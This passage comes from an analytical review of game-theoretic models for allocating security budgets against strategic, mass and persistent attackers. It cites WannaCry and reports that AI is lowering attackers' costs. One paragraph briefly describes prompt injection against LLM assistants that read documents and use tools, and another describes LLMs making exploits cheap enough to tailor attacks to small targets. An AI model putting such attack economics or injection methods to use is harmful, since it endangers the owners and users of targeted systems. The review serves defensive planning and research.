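
With the double counting removed, training nobody has a worst-case cost of 100. The minimax plan is to train once a year about 98% of the time and twice a year otherwise, which limits the worst-case cost to about 65.5. The earlier result that the hospital shouldn't train anyone came from that error.

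The comparison of the hospital's three plans instead treated 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 as exposure, the chance that one attempt gets through to somebody in the group. Panda and colleagues based the figures on each group's contact with outsiders, which fits this reading. Exposure is a fact about the hospital, so a model can multiply by it and still let the attacker choose the group.

Exposure rises if the attacker can try again. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts gets through is $1 - (1 - R_i)^n$.

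| Attempts on the chosen group | Expected loss, ICT | Clinical | Administrative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 25 | 20 |
| 2 | 36 | 37.5 | 24 |
| 3 | 48.8 | 43.8 | 24.8 |
| Very many | 100 | 50 | 25 |

From the third attempt on, the ICT group is the worst target. A hospital that ranks its groups by exposure therefore assumes that attackers give up quickly.

### Attackers who may or may not respond

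Some attackers study the defences and some don't, and a defender may not know which kind to expect. Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, put both in one formula. With probability $q$ the attacker is strategic, sees the defences and strikes where the expected loss is largest. Otherwise the attacker picks target $i$ with a fixed probability $h_i$, whatever the defender does. If $c_i$ is the money spent on target $i$ and $p_i(c_i)$ the chance that an attack there succeeds, the defender minimises

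$$q\,\max_i\, p_i(c_i) A_i \;+\; (1-q) \sum_i h_i\, p_i(c_i) A_i$$

At $q = 1$ this is the worst-target objective, and at $q = 0$ it is the summed-loss objective.

They applied the formula to 47 US urban areas, valuing each area at its estimated expected property losses from terrorism. The budget was $675 million, the total of federal urban security grants for 2004. In the example below, spending $100 million on a city cuts its loss by 63%, and a non-strategic attacker is equally likely to strike New York or Chicago. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

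| City | Value | Spending if $q$ = 0 | $q$ = 0.5 | $q$ = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York | 413 | 400 | 323 | 298 |
| Chicago | 115 | 273 | 195 | 171 |
| San Francisco | 57 | 0 | 84 | 100 |
| Washington | 36 | 0 | 38 | 54 |
| Los Angeles | 34 | 0 | 33 | 49 |
| Philadelphia | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The columns add up to about 673, slightly less than the stated budget. As a strategic attacker becomes more likely, money moves from the two cities in the forecast to the other four. At $q = 0.8$ the plan is already the pure worst-target plan, with the same loss of 20.9 in all six cities, so a higher $q$ would not change it.

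The shift to equal losses is complete when $q$ reaches about 0.6. Starting from equal losses, giving New York and Chicago another $3 million each means taking $2 million from each of San Francisco, Washington and Los Angeles. For small transfers in this ratio, the loss in New York and Chicago falls about one and a half times as fast as the loss in the other three rises. The transfer is worthwhile only if a non-strategic attacker is more than two thirds as likely as a strategic one, which means $q$ below 0.6.

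The next table gives the expected loss from one attack under each plan.

| Plan | Strategic attacker | Non-strategic attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust the forecast ($q$ = 0) | 57.0 | 7.5 |
| Even odds ($q$ = 0.5) | 24.5 | 16.4 |
| Defend the worst target ($q$ = 0.8 or more) | 20.9 | 20.9 |

Defending the worst target adds 13.4 to the loss if the attacker is non-strategic, while relying on the forecast adds 36.1 if the attacker is strategic. Relying on the forecast is therefore better only if the chance of a non-strategic attacker is above 73%. Shan and Zhuang found break-even points of 73% or more in all twelve of their main settings. When they varied the budget, the lowest was above 58%, though they acknowledge that the break-even point can fall below half in extreme cases.

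In three of the twelve settings, the non-strategic attacker is equally likely to strike any of the 47 areas, and all the plans are the same. This is the same as the hospital budget case in which every target responds equally well to money, so the summed-loss and worst-target objectives lead to the same plan.

The result favours worst-target planning partly because of the model's assumptions. The defender and the strategic attacker place the same value on each city, so the defender knows the attacker's valuations exactly. These values are also expected losses, and if they already reflect how likely an attack on each city is, the model counts that likelihood twice, as in the hospital example. Still, Shan and Zhuang's conclusion that the real grants neglected the most valuable targets seems fair. New York received $47 million in 2004, and Fresno, with expected losses of $0.2 million, received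 $7 million. Their model allocates money to Fresno only when protection is about a hundred times as effective as in the example.

### Waiting to see where the attack comes

Attackers can also show a defender where the weak points are. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) models a defender with one asset and many possible ways in. The defender knows what each safeguard costs but has only a rough idea of how hard each attack is. The attacker knows exactly how hard each one is, uses the cheapest route still open, and attacks only if the attack is profitable. This is a weakest-link system in the strict sense, because one open route is enough for an attacker to get in.

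Suppose a firm has ten possible flaws, of which attackers can exploit just one, and fixing each costs $10,000. Fixing all ten costs $100,000. If the firm waits for a breach and then fixes the flaw the attacker used, it pays $10,000 plus the cost of the breach. Waiting is cheaper if a breach costs less than $90,000.

Böhme and Moore's main example has 25 threats. The cheapest attack is expected to cost the attacker $15,000, and each of the others $1,000 more than the one before. A successful attack costs the defender $25,000. They compare a defender who must buy all safeguards at the start with one who can add them after seeing attacks. In their results, $\sigma$ measures the defender's uncertainty about the attackers' costs, and "return" means return on security spending.

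| | $\sigma$ = 0 | $\sigma$ = 1 | $\sigma$ = 4 | $\sigma$ = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buy once: safeguards | 11 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy once: rounds with an attack | 0% | 2.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Buy once: return | 51.5% | 31.2% | none | none |
| Add later: safeguards at the start | 11 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Add later: rounds with an attack | 0% | 6.1% | 15.7% | 32.7% |
| Add later: return | 51.5% | 52.8% | 35.2% | 18.9% |

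With no uncertainty, the defender blocks the eleven attacks that cost $25,000 or less and never suffers a breach. With a little uncertainty, a defender who can buy only once adds a twelfth safeguard as a precaution. A defender who can add more later starts with nine safeguards and accepts more attacks, but gets a much better return because later spending goes to routes attackers have used. With a lot of uncertainty, the defender who can buy only once buys nothing.

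Böhme and Moore add that a large fixed cost for safeguards makes early protection more attractive at moderate levels of uncertainty. They also warn that the defender's best plan may be bad for everyone else, because the model leaves out harm to them. For example, a shop that waits for a breach before fixing its website may save money at its customers' expense.

The main real-world example is payment cards in the UK. Banks expected that replacing signatures with chips and PINs would reduce fraud in shops and the use of lost and stolen cards within the country, and it did. But criminals kept cloning UK cards and used them to withdraw money from foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection. Fraud on purchases made without the card present, such as online and telephone orders, rose much higher than the banks had forecast. Many banks then began to issue card readers that check PINs for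 online payments.

The banks planned their defences around past fraud, and the fraud moved once those defences were in place. This is good evidence that card criminals adapt, but weaker evidence for the model's numbers, because Böhme and Moore's chart of how much each type of card fraud costs the criminal uses hypothetical values. The growth of online shopping probably also caused some of the rise in fraud without the card present.

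A defender who waits for attacks before adjusting its spending needs a rule for moving the money. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) models a company's systems as a map of steps an intruder can take. Money spent on a step makes it more expensive for the intruder. After each attack, the defender moves some of the budget to the steps the intruder used, but still takes earlier attacks into account to avoid overreacting to the latest one.

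They proved that the attacker's average profit under this rule gets as close as one likes to the profit under the best fixed plan, even if the fixed plan's author knew the whole map in advance. For a budget $B$ and a map with $|E|$ steps, the gap after $T$ attacks is roughly

$$B\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln |E|}{2T}}$$

plus a smaller term. On a map with 100 equally defensible steps, the gap is at most about a fifth of the budget after 100 attacks and a twentieth after 1,000.

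A defender can use the learning rule without forecasting what attackers want, which can be a large advantage. Suppose ten systems look alike and only one contains anything worth stealing. A defender who doesn't know which one has to spread the budget evenly, so the attacker's return is ten times what it would be against a defender who knew. A defender who follows the learning rule soon finds out which system matters.

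The proof assumes that the defender can move money freely and that no single attack is catastrophic. Barth and colleagues say their approach does not suit catastrophic attacks, because the defender has no next round in which to apply what it learned. A shop can learn from repeated losses to card fraud, but a clinic that would close after losing its patient records would have no chance to.

### Making an attack unprofitable

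So far, the attacker has chosen where to strike, but an attacker can also choose how hard to try. Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, added this choice to Gordon and Loeb's model of spending on a single set of information. The attacker makes $y$ attempts at a cost of $c$ each, every attempt succeeds with probability $s$, and one success is worth $G$. The attacker therefore maximises

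$$G\,\big[1 - (1-s)^y\big] - c\,y$$

The attacker makes no attempts at all if

$$s \le 1 - e^{-c/G}$$

Ebel and Mitra call the spending needed to bring $s$ down to this threshold the price of deterrence. In one of their examples, a breach is worth $100,000 to the attacker and an attempt costs $10,000, which puts the threshold at 9.5%. The table uses their formulas, which allow fractions of an attempt.

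| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Attempts the attacker makes | Chance of a breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 1.7 | 94% |
| 50% | 2.8 | 86% |
| 24% | 3.7 | 63% |
| 15% | 3.0 | 38% |
| 9.5% or less | 0 | 0% |

An attacker needs only one or two attempts to breach a weakly protected system. Initial improvements in protection make the attacker try harder, which cancels much of their benefit. The attacker's effort falls only when success becomes rare.

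The defender in the example would also lose $100,000 in a breach. If the system starts with a vulnerability of 50%, the optimal spending under Gordon and Loeb's original formula is about $17,900, which lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds to 14%. That amount would be right for exactly one attempt, but this attacker would make about three, giving a 36% chance of a breach. Spending another $6,000 would deter the attacker altogether and avoid an expected loss of $36,000.

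Ebel and Mitra proved that the defender's best choice is always to pay the full price of deterrence, spend nothing, or spend a partial amount and accept some attacks. In this example, partial spending is never best. The price of deterrence rises with the system's initial vulnerability, and the defender should pay it until vulnerability reaches about 80%. At 79% the price is nearly $90,000, about 90% of the possible loss and far above Gordon and Loeb's 37% ceiling. At 80% it exceeds the expected loss from doing nothing, so the best spending drops to zero. Partial spending can be best under Gordon and Loeb's other family of breach functions.

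Thresholds like this affect how a firm should divide its budget. Suppose a firm has $24,000 to protect two such systems, each with a vulnerability of 50%, and attackers decide separately how much effort to put into each. Splitting the money equally leaves a 59% chance of a breach at each system and an expected total loss of about $118,000. Spending it all on one system deters attacks there and leaves the other with an expected loss of $86,000. Minimising the summed loss therefore means protecting only one system, while minimising the loss at the worst target means splitting the budget, because the largest expected loss is then $59,000 instead of $86,000.

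A defender who aims exactly at the threshold also relies on a good estimate of the attacker's costs. If an attempt costs $8,000 instead of $10,000, a system at 9.5% is worth attacking again, and the chance of a breach rises from zero to 20%. Ebel and Mitra also assume that repeated attempts are independent, which exaggerates the danger when a failed attempt shows that the flaw isn't there.

### Faster repair in place of prevention

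In Ebel and Mitra's model, the defender can spend money only to make a breach less likely. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, let the defender also limit how long a breach lasts. Their model is meant for systems built on large language models, such as an assistant that reads documents and uses tools. An attacker can hide instructions in a document, and a developer who blocks one wording may leave another that works.

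The model is a race to find a flaw. The defender finds and fixes flaws at a rate $m$, which depends on spending on automated testing and on human testers who play the attacker. The attacker searches at a rate $ra$, where $a$ is the effort and $r$ its productivity, and pays $c_A$ per unit of effort. If the attacker wins the race, the flaw is worth $v$ per unit of time until the defender's incident team repairs it, at a rate $\mu$. The attacker's expected profit is

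$$\frac{v}{\mu} \cdot \frac{ra}{ra + m} - c_A\, a$$

The attacker doesn't bother to search if

$$m\,\mu \;\ge\; \frac{v r}{c_A}$$

Since only the product matters, a defender can deter the attacker by finding flaws sooner, repairing breaches faster or doing some of each. If the threshold is 4, the formulas give these results:

| Discovery rate $m$ | Repair rate $\mu$ | Chance of a breach | Expected time under attack |
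| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 29% | 0.29 |
| 1 | 2 | 29% | 0.15 |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 0 |

Doubling the repair rate prevents as many breaches as doubling the discovery rate, because attackers have less reason to look for a flaw that won't stay open for long. It also halves the length of the remaining breaches.

If a defender is paying for both discovery and repair and attacks continue, cheaper repair leads the defender to shift money from discovery to repair. The chance of a breach stays the same, but breaches get shorter. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's examples, a defender who can invest only in discovery raises $m$ to 2.78, while one who can invest in both chooses 1.21 for discovery and 2.30 for repair. Both have a 58% chance of a breach, but the expected time under attack is 0.58 for the first defender and 0.25 for the second.

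Deterrence isn't always worth the cost. With a threshold of 4 and a loss of 8 per unit of time under attack, it is the best choice only if a unit of discovery costs no more than 1 or a unit of repair no more than 0.25. If discovery costs 1.5 and repair costs 2, the defender should buy a little of both and accept a one-in-three chance of a breach. Majumdar and Chavan didn't fit these illustrative figures to data on real attacks.

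The substitution also depends on the attacker earning more the longer the flaw stays open. This is true of an attacker who hijacks an assistant and keeps using it, but not of a thief who can copy a whole database in an hour, because a repair the next day doesn't undo the theft. At Change Healthcare, the intruders spent nine days inside before they deployed the ransomware, so a team that found them in the first week could have prevented the shutdown, though perhaps not the theft of the data.

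## How many targets an attacker can afford

An attacker who abandons unprofitable targets will also add targets only while the next one is profitable. The calculation for an attacker who can hit $m$ targets took $m$ as given, but $m$ depends largely on how much money and work each additional target requires. If one more target requires almost none, the attacker goes after all of them and the defender's losses add up. If each target takes weeks of work, the attacker has to choose, and the worst target matters most.

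### Paying by the campaign or by the victim

Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, worked out what this means for ordinary internet users. He called an attack scalable if doubling the number of people attacked less than doubles the cost:

$$C(2N) < 2\,C(N)$$

$C(N)$ is the cost of attacking $N$ people. Bulk email is scalable, but individually researched messages are not, because twice as many messages take twice as much work.

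One documented spam campaign sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If it only broke even, each email cost $0.000008. An attacker who spends an hour on each person, at a minimum wage of $7.25, would reach 386 people for the same $2,800.

An attacker's revenue is $N \times Y \times V$, where $Y$ is the share of people who fall for the attack (the yield) and $V$ is the average amount taken from each victim. To match the mass mailer, the targeted attacker has to make up a 900,000-fold gap in $N$ with a higher yield or more money from each victim. In one experiment, 16% of people fell for a generic phishing email and 72% for a personalised one, 4.5 times as many. With that advantage, the targeted attacker would still have to take about 200,000 times as much from each victim.

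Herley concludes that targeted attackers need wealth to be held by few people and visible to outsiders. Fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth, so attackers who put effort into each victim should ignore nearly everyone else. Most people therefore never face most attacks, however badly they protect themselves.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to the targeted attacker, because real spam has a far lower yield than 16%. For spam selling medicines, Herley cites a yield of 8 in 100 million, which would mean 28 sales of about $100 each in the campaign above. An attacker who spent an hour on each of 386 people would earn the same by taking $100 from 28 of them, or 7%. Herley accepts that such low yields leave room for targeted attacks. These are profitable if an hour of work brings in more than it costs, which doesn't require rich victims.

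Four years later, Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, made this profit condition the centre of the argument:

$$E[G] - C > 0$$

$E[G]$ is the average gain over all attacks, including the failures, and $C$ is the average cost, including the cost of finding victims and turning access into money. Turning access into money can be the hardest step, because banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers. Thieves therefore need accomplices to pass the money on, and each accomplice is useful only once or twice. Herley argues that the supply of accomplices limits this kind of theft more than the supply of stolen passwords does.

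If attacks cost nothing, the condition would not rule out any target, and everyone would have to defend against everything. Herley thinks costs are the main thing limiting attackers. There were about two billion internet users at the time, so even with two million attackers, there would have been a thousand users for each.

A price per target affects a defender's plans in a way that a fixed $m$ doesn't capture. The hospital's summed-loss plan left losses of 4.5, 8.9 and 17.9 in its three user groups, and its worst-target plan left 12.0 in each. Suppose the attacker gains a tenth of what the hospital loses and attacks every group where that gain exceeds the price.

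| Attacker's cost per group | Hospital's loss, summed-loss plan | Hospital's loss, worst-target plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 31.3 | 36.1 |
| 1 | 17.9 | 36.1 |
| 1.5 | 17.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |

The worst-target plan makes all three groups equally attractive, so none is worth attacking once an attack costs more than 1.2. Just below that cost, the hospital loses twice as much as it would under the other plan. High attack costs alone therefore don't justify the worst-target objective. It suits defense against an attacker who lacks the time or people to attack every profitable target.

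### Finding one victim in ten thousand

An attacker who can't afford to attack everyone has to work out who is worth attacking. Herley treats this like a medical test. Suppose a share $d$ of the population would be profitable to attack, and the attacker needs at least a share $T$ of attacks to succeed. The attacker looks for a sign, such as an occupation or an address, that is commoner among profitable victims. When $d$ is small, Bayes' theorem gives

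$$P(\text{profitable} \mid \text{sign}) \approx d \times \frac{P(\text{sign} \mid \text{profitable})}{P(\text{sign} \mid \text{not profitable})}$$

This probability must be at least $T$, so the sign has to be at least $T/d$ times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. If 1 person in 10,000 is profitable and 1 attack in 20 must succeed, the sign has to be at least 500 times as common among profitable victims.

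In a town of a million people, for instance, 100 would be profitable. A sign that half of them share picks out 50, and the attacker can afford 950 mistakes. The sign may therefore appear in fewer than one in a thousand of the other 999,900 people. (The exact ratio is 526, since the formula is an approximation.)

Few tests are that good. By Herley's figures, a positive mammogram is about 14.5 times as common among women with breast cancer as among those without it. Doctors have had decades of data to learn from, but attackers have to find victims before they can learn how to recognize them.

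An attacker who uses a stricter sign to choose targets also misses more of the profitable ones. In one of Herley's examples, 1 person in 100,000 is profitable and 1 attack in 10 must succeed, so the sign has to be about 10,000 times as common among profitable people as among everyone else. With the fairly good test he assumes, the attacker finds less than 1% of the profitable victims.

In another example, Herley says that a sign which gives a 90% chance of a profitable victim when 1 person in 100 is profitable gives only a 0.09% chance when 1 in 100,000 is. Without his approximation, the second figure is about 0.9%, which is still a poor bet for anyone who has to spend an hour on each attempt.

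Herley (2012) used the same reasoning in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* Sending the emails takes little effort, but the conversations that follow take time. A notorious story puts off almost everyone except the few people likely to pay, so the scammer doesn't waste time on the others.

### Why careless users mostly escape

Scalable attacks don't require the attacker to find victims, but they have to be profitable across a whole population. Florêncio and Herley began *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) by observing that most people ignore most security advice and come to little harm. In one survey they cite, 90% of people reused passwords across accounts and 20% had used a pet's name or a significant date. Yet estimates suggest that fewer than 5% of users had an account hijacked in a year.

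They write the mass attacker's expected profit from attack $k$ on $N$ users as

$$U(k) = (1 - s) \sum_i p_i(k)\, G_i \;-\; C(N,k)$$

where $p_i(k)$ is the chance that user $i$ falls for the attack, $G_i$ is the gain if so, and $s$ is the chance that a bank or other provider stops the fraud. The attacker picks the $k$ with the largest total profit. An attacker who wants one particular person instead picks whatever works best on that person for the money.

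In the invented example below, three users represent a whole population. Each has $100 to lose, the attacks cost the same, and no bank intervenes. The figures are the attacks' chances of success.

| User | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Third | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Total | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The mass attacker uses attack A and takes $90 on average. The second and third users never face the attacks they are most vulnerable to, because those attacks earn less overall. Three attackers who each studied one user would take $160 in total.

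Florêncio and Herley give the example of a bank password that is the name of the customer's dog. Suppose 1% of customers choose such a password, 1% have a dog whose name a program could find online, and 1% have a bank username that a program could find. If these are independent, one customer in a million is exposed. Every attacker who tries this can find the same accounts just as easily, so if a hundred of them try, they share the proceeds. If an exposed account holds $100, each attacker earns an average of $1 for every million people researched. Customers who use their dog's name escape because there are too few of them for the attack to cover the cost of the search.

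Here somebody who makes no effort can be safe as long as most others make some, unlike in the weakest-target game, where the least protected machine is always compromised.

Florêncio and Herley say that the mass attacker faces a "sum-of-efforts" defence, which is easy to confuse with the summed-loss objective. Their phrase describes how an attacker's revenue falls as millions of separate users make more effort, even if each user cares only about their own bank account and knows nothing about the others. The summed-loss objective is that of a single defender dividing a budget to minimise total loss.

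The two sums overlap if one organisation protects many of the attacker's victims. Suppose an attack on a bank's customers costs $5,000 to run, and 1,000 customers would each lose $100. If the bank protects all but 100 of them, the attacker still makes a profit and the loss is $10,000. If it protects all but 40, the attacker would earn only $4,000 and so does not attack, which leaves the last 40 safe too. A planner who assumed that the attack would happen anyway would value protecting the additional 60 customers at $6,000, although it saves $10,000.

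Florêncio and Herley model only strangers who attack consumers for money. They leave out revenge, curiosity and advanced persistent threats, and they expect some high-value users to face an attacker who looks for their weakest point.

### How few flaws mass attackers use

Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, tested a related idea on records of real attacks. Earlier studies had found that web attackers used only about 100 of some 50,000 known vulnerabilities. Allodi and colleagues' explanation is that attackers prefer to keep using the exploits they have, because an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a particular flaw, is expensive to build but cheap to reuse.

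In their model, the number of machines that an exploit can reach after time $t$ is

$$N \theta\, e^{-\lambda t}$$

where $N$ is the number of machines, $\theta$ is the share with the flaw and $\lambda$ is the speed at which owners fix it. The attacker builds a new exploit only when the old one no longer earns enough. A second exploit for the same version of the same program would reach almost the same machines, so the model predicts that mass attackers won't pay for one.

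Allodi and colleagues analysed about 2.3 million observations from the security company Symantec, covering more than a million computers for up to three years. For pairs of attacks on the same machine, they checked whether the second used the same flaw as the first.

Repeated attacks on the same flaw were the most common kind in all four groups of software studied. Attacks on different flaws in the same version were generally the least common. The clearest exception was a pair of flaws in Internet Explorer 7, but the second exploit was nearly a copy of the first and would have taken almost no effort to write. The results for server software were mixed. Attackers were also slow to switch exploits. A machine was more likely to receive an attack on a new flaw than on an old one only after about 800 days, and about 20% of attacks 1,000 days apart still used the same exploit.

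This is good evidence that mass attackers reuse a small set of tools, but weaker evidence about why. Allodi and colleagues raise the possibilities that few people can write reliable exploits and that attackers may have trouble finding all the services they need. Their regressions explain only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines an attack hit, and the data come from Symantec's customers and are more than a decade old.

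The finding is still useful for the dispute over whether to treat attack probabilities as fixed. Mass attackers respond to the average defences of millions of machines. A firm with 200 computers that fixes a popular flaw doesn't change how much attackers earn from the flaw worldwide, so it can treat the chance of that attack as given. Estimates of that chance should also stay useful for a while, since attackers are slow to move on. For commodity attacks, then, a planner who adds up expected losses makes a smaller mistake than the examples with watchful attackers suggest.

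### WannaCry in the NHS

In May 2017 a self-spreading program called WannaCry locked computers around the world and demanded a ransom. The National Audit Office, which audits UK government spending, found that the attack disrupted about a third of the 236 National Health Service (NHS) trusts in England, which run hospitals and other services, and infected nearly 600 general practices. NHS England estimated that the service cancelled more than 19,000 appointments. The infected organisations were running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows, and the NHS's technology body had told trusts weeks earlier to install the patch.

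WannaCry's makers did not single out the NHS. Once the program existed, infecting another GP practice took them no extra effort, so small practices were hit along with large hospitals. The national loss was the sum of the damage at many sites, so installing a cheap fix everywhere would have prevented far more of it than spending the whole budget on the most important hospital.

The auditors also reported that no NHS organisation paid the ransom. The attackers therefore earned nothing from the NHS while causing a great deal of damage there. Herley's profit condition can explain which attacks people keep running, but it doesn't limit the harm of any one attack, and it doesn't rule out attacks by someone who has misjudged the profit or doesn't care about it.

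Adding up the losses may even have understated the damage. When one hospital's systems fail, its neighbours can take emergency patients. That is much harder when the neighbours' systems fail on the same day, so ten simultaneous failures can do more than ten times as much damage as one.

### When attacks get cheaper

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has described a recent fall in attackers' costs. As of 3 November 2026, officials had seen a surge in newly discovered flaws but no matching rise in their exploitation, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later, the agency reported in the blog post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Widely available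 software, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models, had made attacks faster, more persistent and less expensive, although none of the weaknesses attackers used were new.

Cheaper attacks make smaller targets profitable. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini et al., 2025) calculates the value of an exploit as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit. If the profit is $10 per victim and the exploit costs $100,000, the attacker needs more than 10,000 victims to make money. If language models cut the cost to $1,000, the attacker needs just over 100. A program with a few thousand users, previously too few to cover the cost, can become profitable to attack.

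The same change would weaken the pattern that Allodi and colleagues found. In their model, an attacker who may use any flaw at any time is the limiting case in which new exploits cost nothing.

Lower costs per victim also make victims easier to find. Suppose again that 1 person in 10,000 is profitable to attack and a successful attack earns $2,000.

| Cost per attack | Attacks the attacker can afford per success | How many times commoner the sign must be |
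| --- | --- | --- |
| $100 | 20 | 500 |
| $10 | 200 | 50 |
| $1 | 2,000 | 5 |
| $0.20 | 10,000 | 1 |

At about $3 per attack, a sign as informative as a mammogram would be good enough for choosing targets. At 20 cents, the attacker needs no sign and can attack everyone. People who escaped because attackers couldn't distinguish them from unprofitable victims would then lose that protection.

Carlini and colleagues distinguish attackers who put great effort into one valuable target from those who reach millions of people with the same attack. They argue that language models could let attackers tailor an attack to each victim on a large scale, although in 2025 some of the attacks they tried were still too expensive to run widely. In the example with three users, tailoring would raise the total loss from $90 to $160. A defender responsible for all three would then want to minimise

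$$\sum_i A_i \, \max_k \, p_i(k)$$

Losses still add up across users, but each user's loss now depends on the attack that user resists worst. This combines the summed-loss objective with the reasoning behind the worst-target objective and makes neglect more expensive. Removing attack A would save only $20 of the $160, because the second and third users are more vulnerable to other attacks.

Some costs may fall more slowly than the cost of breaking in. A thief who can break into accounts for pennies still needs accomplices to get the money out. Cheap attacks also attract competitors, who share the same victims. These limits affect how much attackers earn, but victims can suffer without paying anyone, as those in the NHS did during WannaCry.

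### Whether defenders can keep up

Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, looked at the defender's side of the same change. At present, copies of one attack usually all succeed or all fail against a given target. Lohn asks what would happen if AI agents made every attempt different. If a target has $n$ independent layers of defence, each of which fails against an attempt with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $N$ attempts gets through is

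$$1 - (1 - p^n)^N$$

The table shows how many attempts the target can face with only a 0.1% chance of a breach, assuming each layer fails 43% of the time.

| Layers | Attempts |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 5 |
| 15 | 315 |
| 20 | 21,000 |
| 27 | 7.9 million |

Each extra layer of defence multiplies the number of attempts an attacker needs by about 2.3, so about three more layers offset a tenfold increase in attacks. Lohn concludes that small improvements in defence can counter exponential growth in attacks.

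Attackers who learn are more dangerous. In another of Lohn's models, a layer stays broken once an attacker has beaten it, and the defender has to detect the attacker before they get through every layer. With 15 layers that each take 20 attempts on average to break, and a 5% chance of detecting each attempt, Lohn puts the chance that any of 100,000 attackers gets through at less than 5%.

That figure is much too low, because the formula gives every attacker the average number of attempts. Some attackers will be lucky and break a layer quickly, before anybody notices. When the calculation allows for this, an attacker passes each layer undetected 51% of the time instead of 38%, and the chance that at least one of the 100,000 gets through all 15 is about 99%. A defender who followed the worked example would therefore almost certainly suffer a breach. Adding seven layers, for a total of 22, brings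 the chance below 5% again, so Lohn's general point still holds.

The models also assume that layers fail independently, and they leave out the price of a layer. A budget has to cover many targets. Suppose a firm has a $10 million system behind ten of Lohn's weak layers and a $10,000 system with none. If each system faces one attempt, a first layer on the small system saves $5,700, while an eleventh on the large one saves about $1,200. If each faces a thousand different attempts, the first layer saves practically nothing, because one of them will get past it, while the eleventh saves about $1 million.

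## Advanced persistent threats: many targets or one prize

Advanced persistent threats (APTs) are attackers who have already decided which organisation they want, so the cost of reaching one more victim matters less to them. Researchers disagree about what APTs do once inside. Panda and colleagues argue that adding up losses is a suitable way to model them, because an APT tries to maximise the defender's overall loss "in a number of different ways". They contrast this with an attacker who wants only the most precious asset, and they accept that the worst-target model is still relevant.

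They give this as a reason, but their case study doesn't test it. Their model also leaves out an intruder's movement from one group to another, which is much of what APTs do.

Fielder and colleagues built their worst-target model for commodity attacks, and Panda and colleagues departed from it. These papers therefore pair the worst-target objective with mass attackers and the summed-loss objective with patient ones. A common view in security is the reverse. On that view, losses from mass attacks add up because they are spread over many victims, while a persistent attacker seeks one prize through the easiest way in, so the weakest point decides the outcome.

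### Choosing a victim and choosing an asset

The common view of APTs owes a lot to essays like Schneier's *Advanced Persistent Threat (APT)* (2011). In this view, ordinary criminals want a thousand credit card numbers and don't care whose, so a firm is fairly safe if it has better protection than most. An APT wants a particular firm, so only the absolute level of that firm's protection matters. *A Dynamic Games Approach to Proactive Defense Strategies against Advanced Persistent Threats* (Huang and Zhu, 2019) likewise distinguishes opportunistic attackers from APTs, which have specific targets and know the victim's systems, valuable assets and defences.

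These accounts describe how attackers choose a victim, but don't settle what the attackers want from it. An intruder determined to get into one particular bank may want its customer records, payment system and directors' email. Schneier's view that an APT picks one organisation is therefore compatible with Panda and colleagues' view that it then goes after many assets.

The term "APT" is used loosely. *Types of Attack* (2012), an essay that rates attackers separately on skill and on how much they target a particular victim, says that any high-end company wants to blame a break-in on an APT. Not every reported APT should therefore be treated as evidence of what such attackers want.

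NIST's glossary defines an *advanced persistent threat* (APT) as an adversary with sophisticated expertise and significant resources that uses several kinds of attack, such as hacking and deception, to establish and extend footholds in the organisations it targets. Its purpose is typically to steal information, impede critical parts of an organisation's mission, or get into position to do so later. The adversary keeps trying over a long period, adapts to the defenders' resistance and is determined to keep the access it needs.

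Two traits of advanced persistent threats affect the choice between expected-loss and weakest-link objectives. An attacker who adapts makes fixed attack probabilities unreliable, and one who keeps trying will get past defences that would stop a single attempt. But NIST doesn't specify whether the attacker wants one asset or many, and the three purposes it lists suggest different answers. An attacker stealing information usually gains from every extra database, a saboteur may need only one system, and an intruder preparing for a later attack may cause no loss for years.

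### Models that add up machines and time

Researchers who build mathematical models of APTs have had to fill this gap with an assumption. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing the risk of advanced persistent threats*, assume that the attacker wants to steal as much sensitive data as possible from one organisation. They define the organisation's risk as

$$\max_{y} \int_0^T \sum_i w_i\, C_i(t)\, dt$$

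Here $C_i(t)$ is the probability that the attacker controls machine $i$ at time $t$, $w_i$ is the loss per unit of time while the attacker controls it, and $y$ is the attacker's division of a fixed budget among the machines. The defender assumes the attacker divides the budget in the most damaging way, but the loss is a total over all machines and the whole campaign.

Time can matter as much as value when losses are added up across machines. Suppose an intruder controls three machines that lose data worth 5, 3 and 1 a week, and stays on them for 4, 10 and 20 weeks. The losses are 20, 30 and 20. The least valuable machine loses as much as the most valuable one because nobody checks it, so the intruder stays five times as long.

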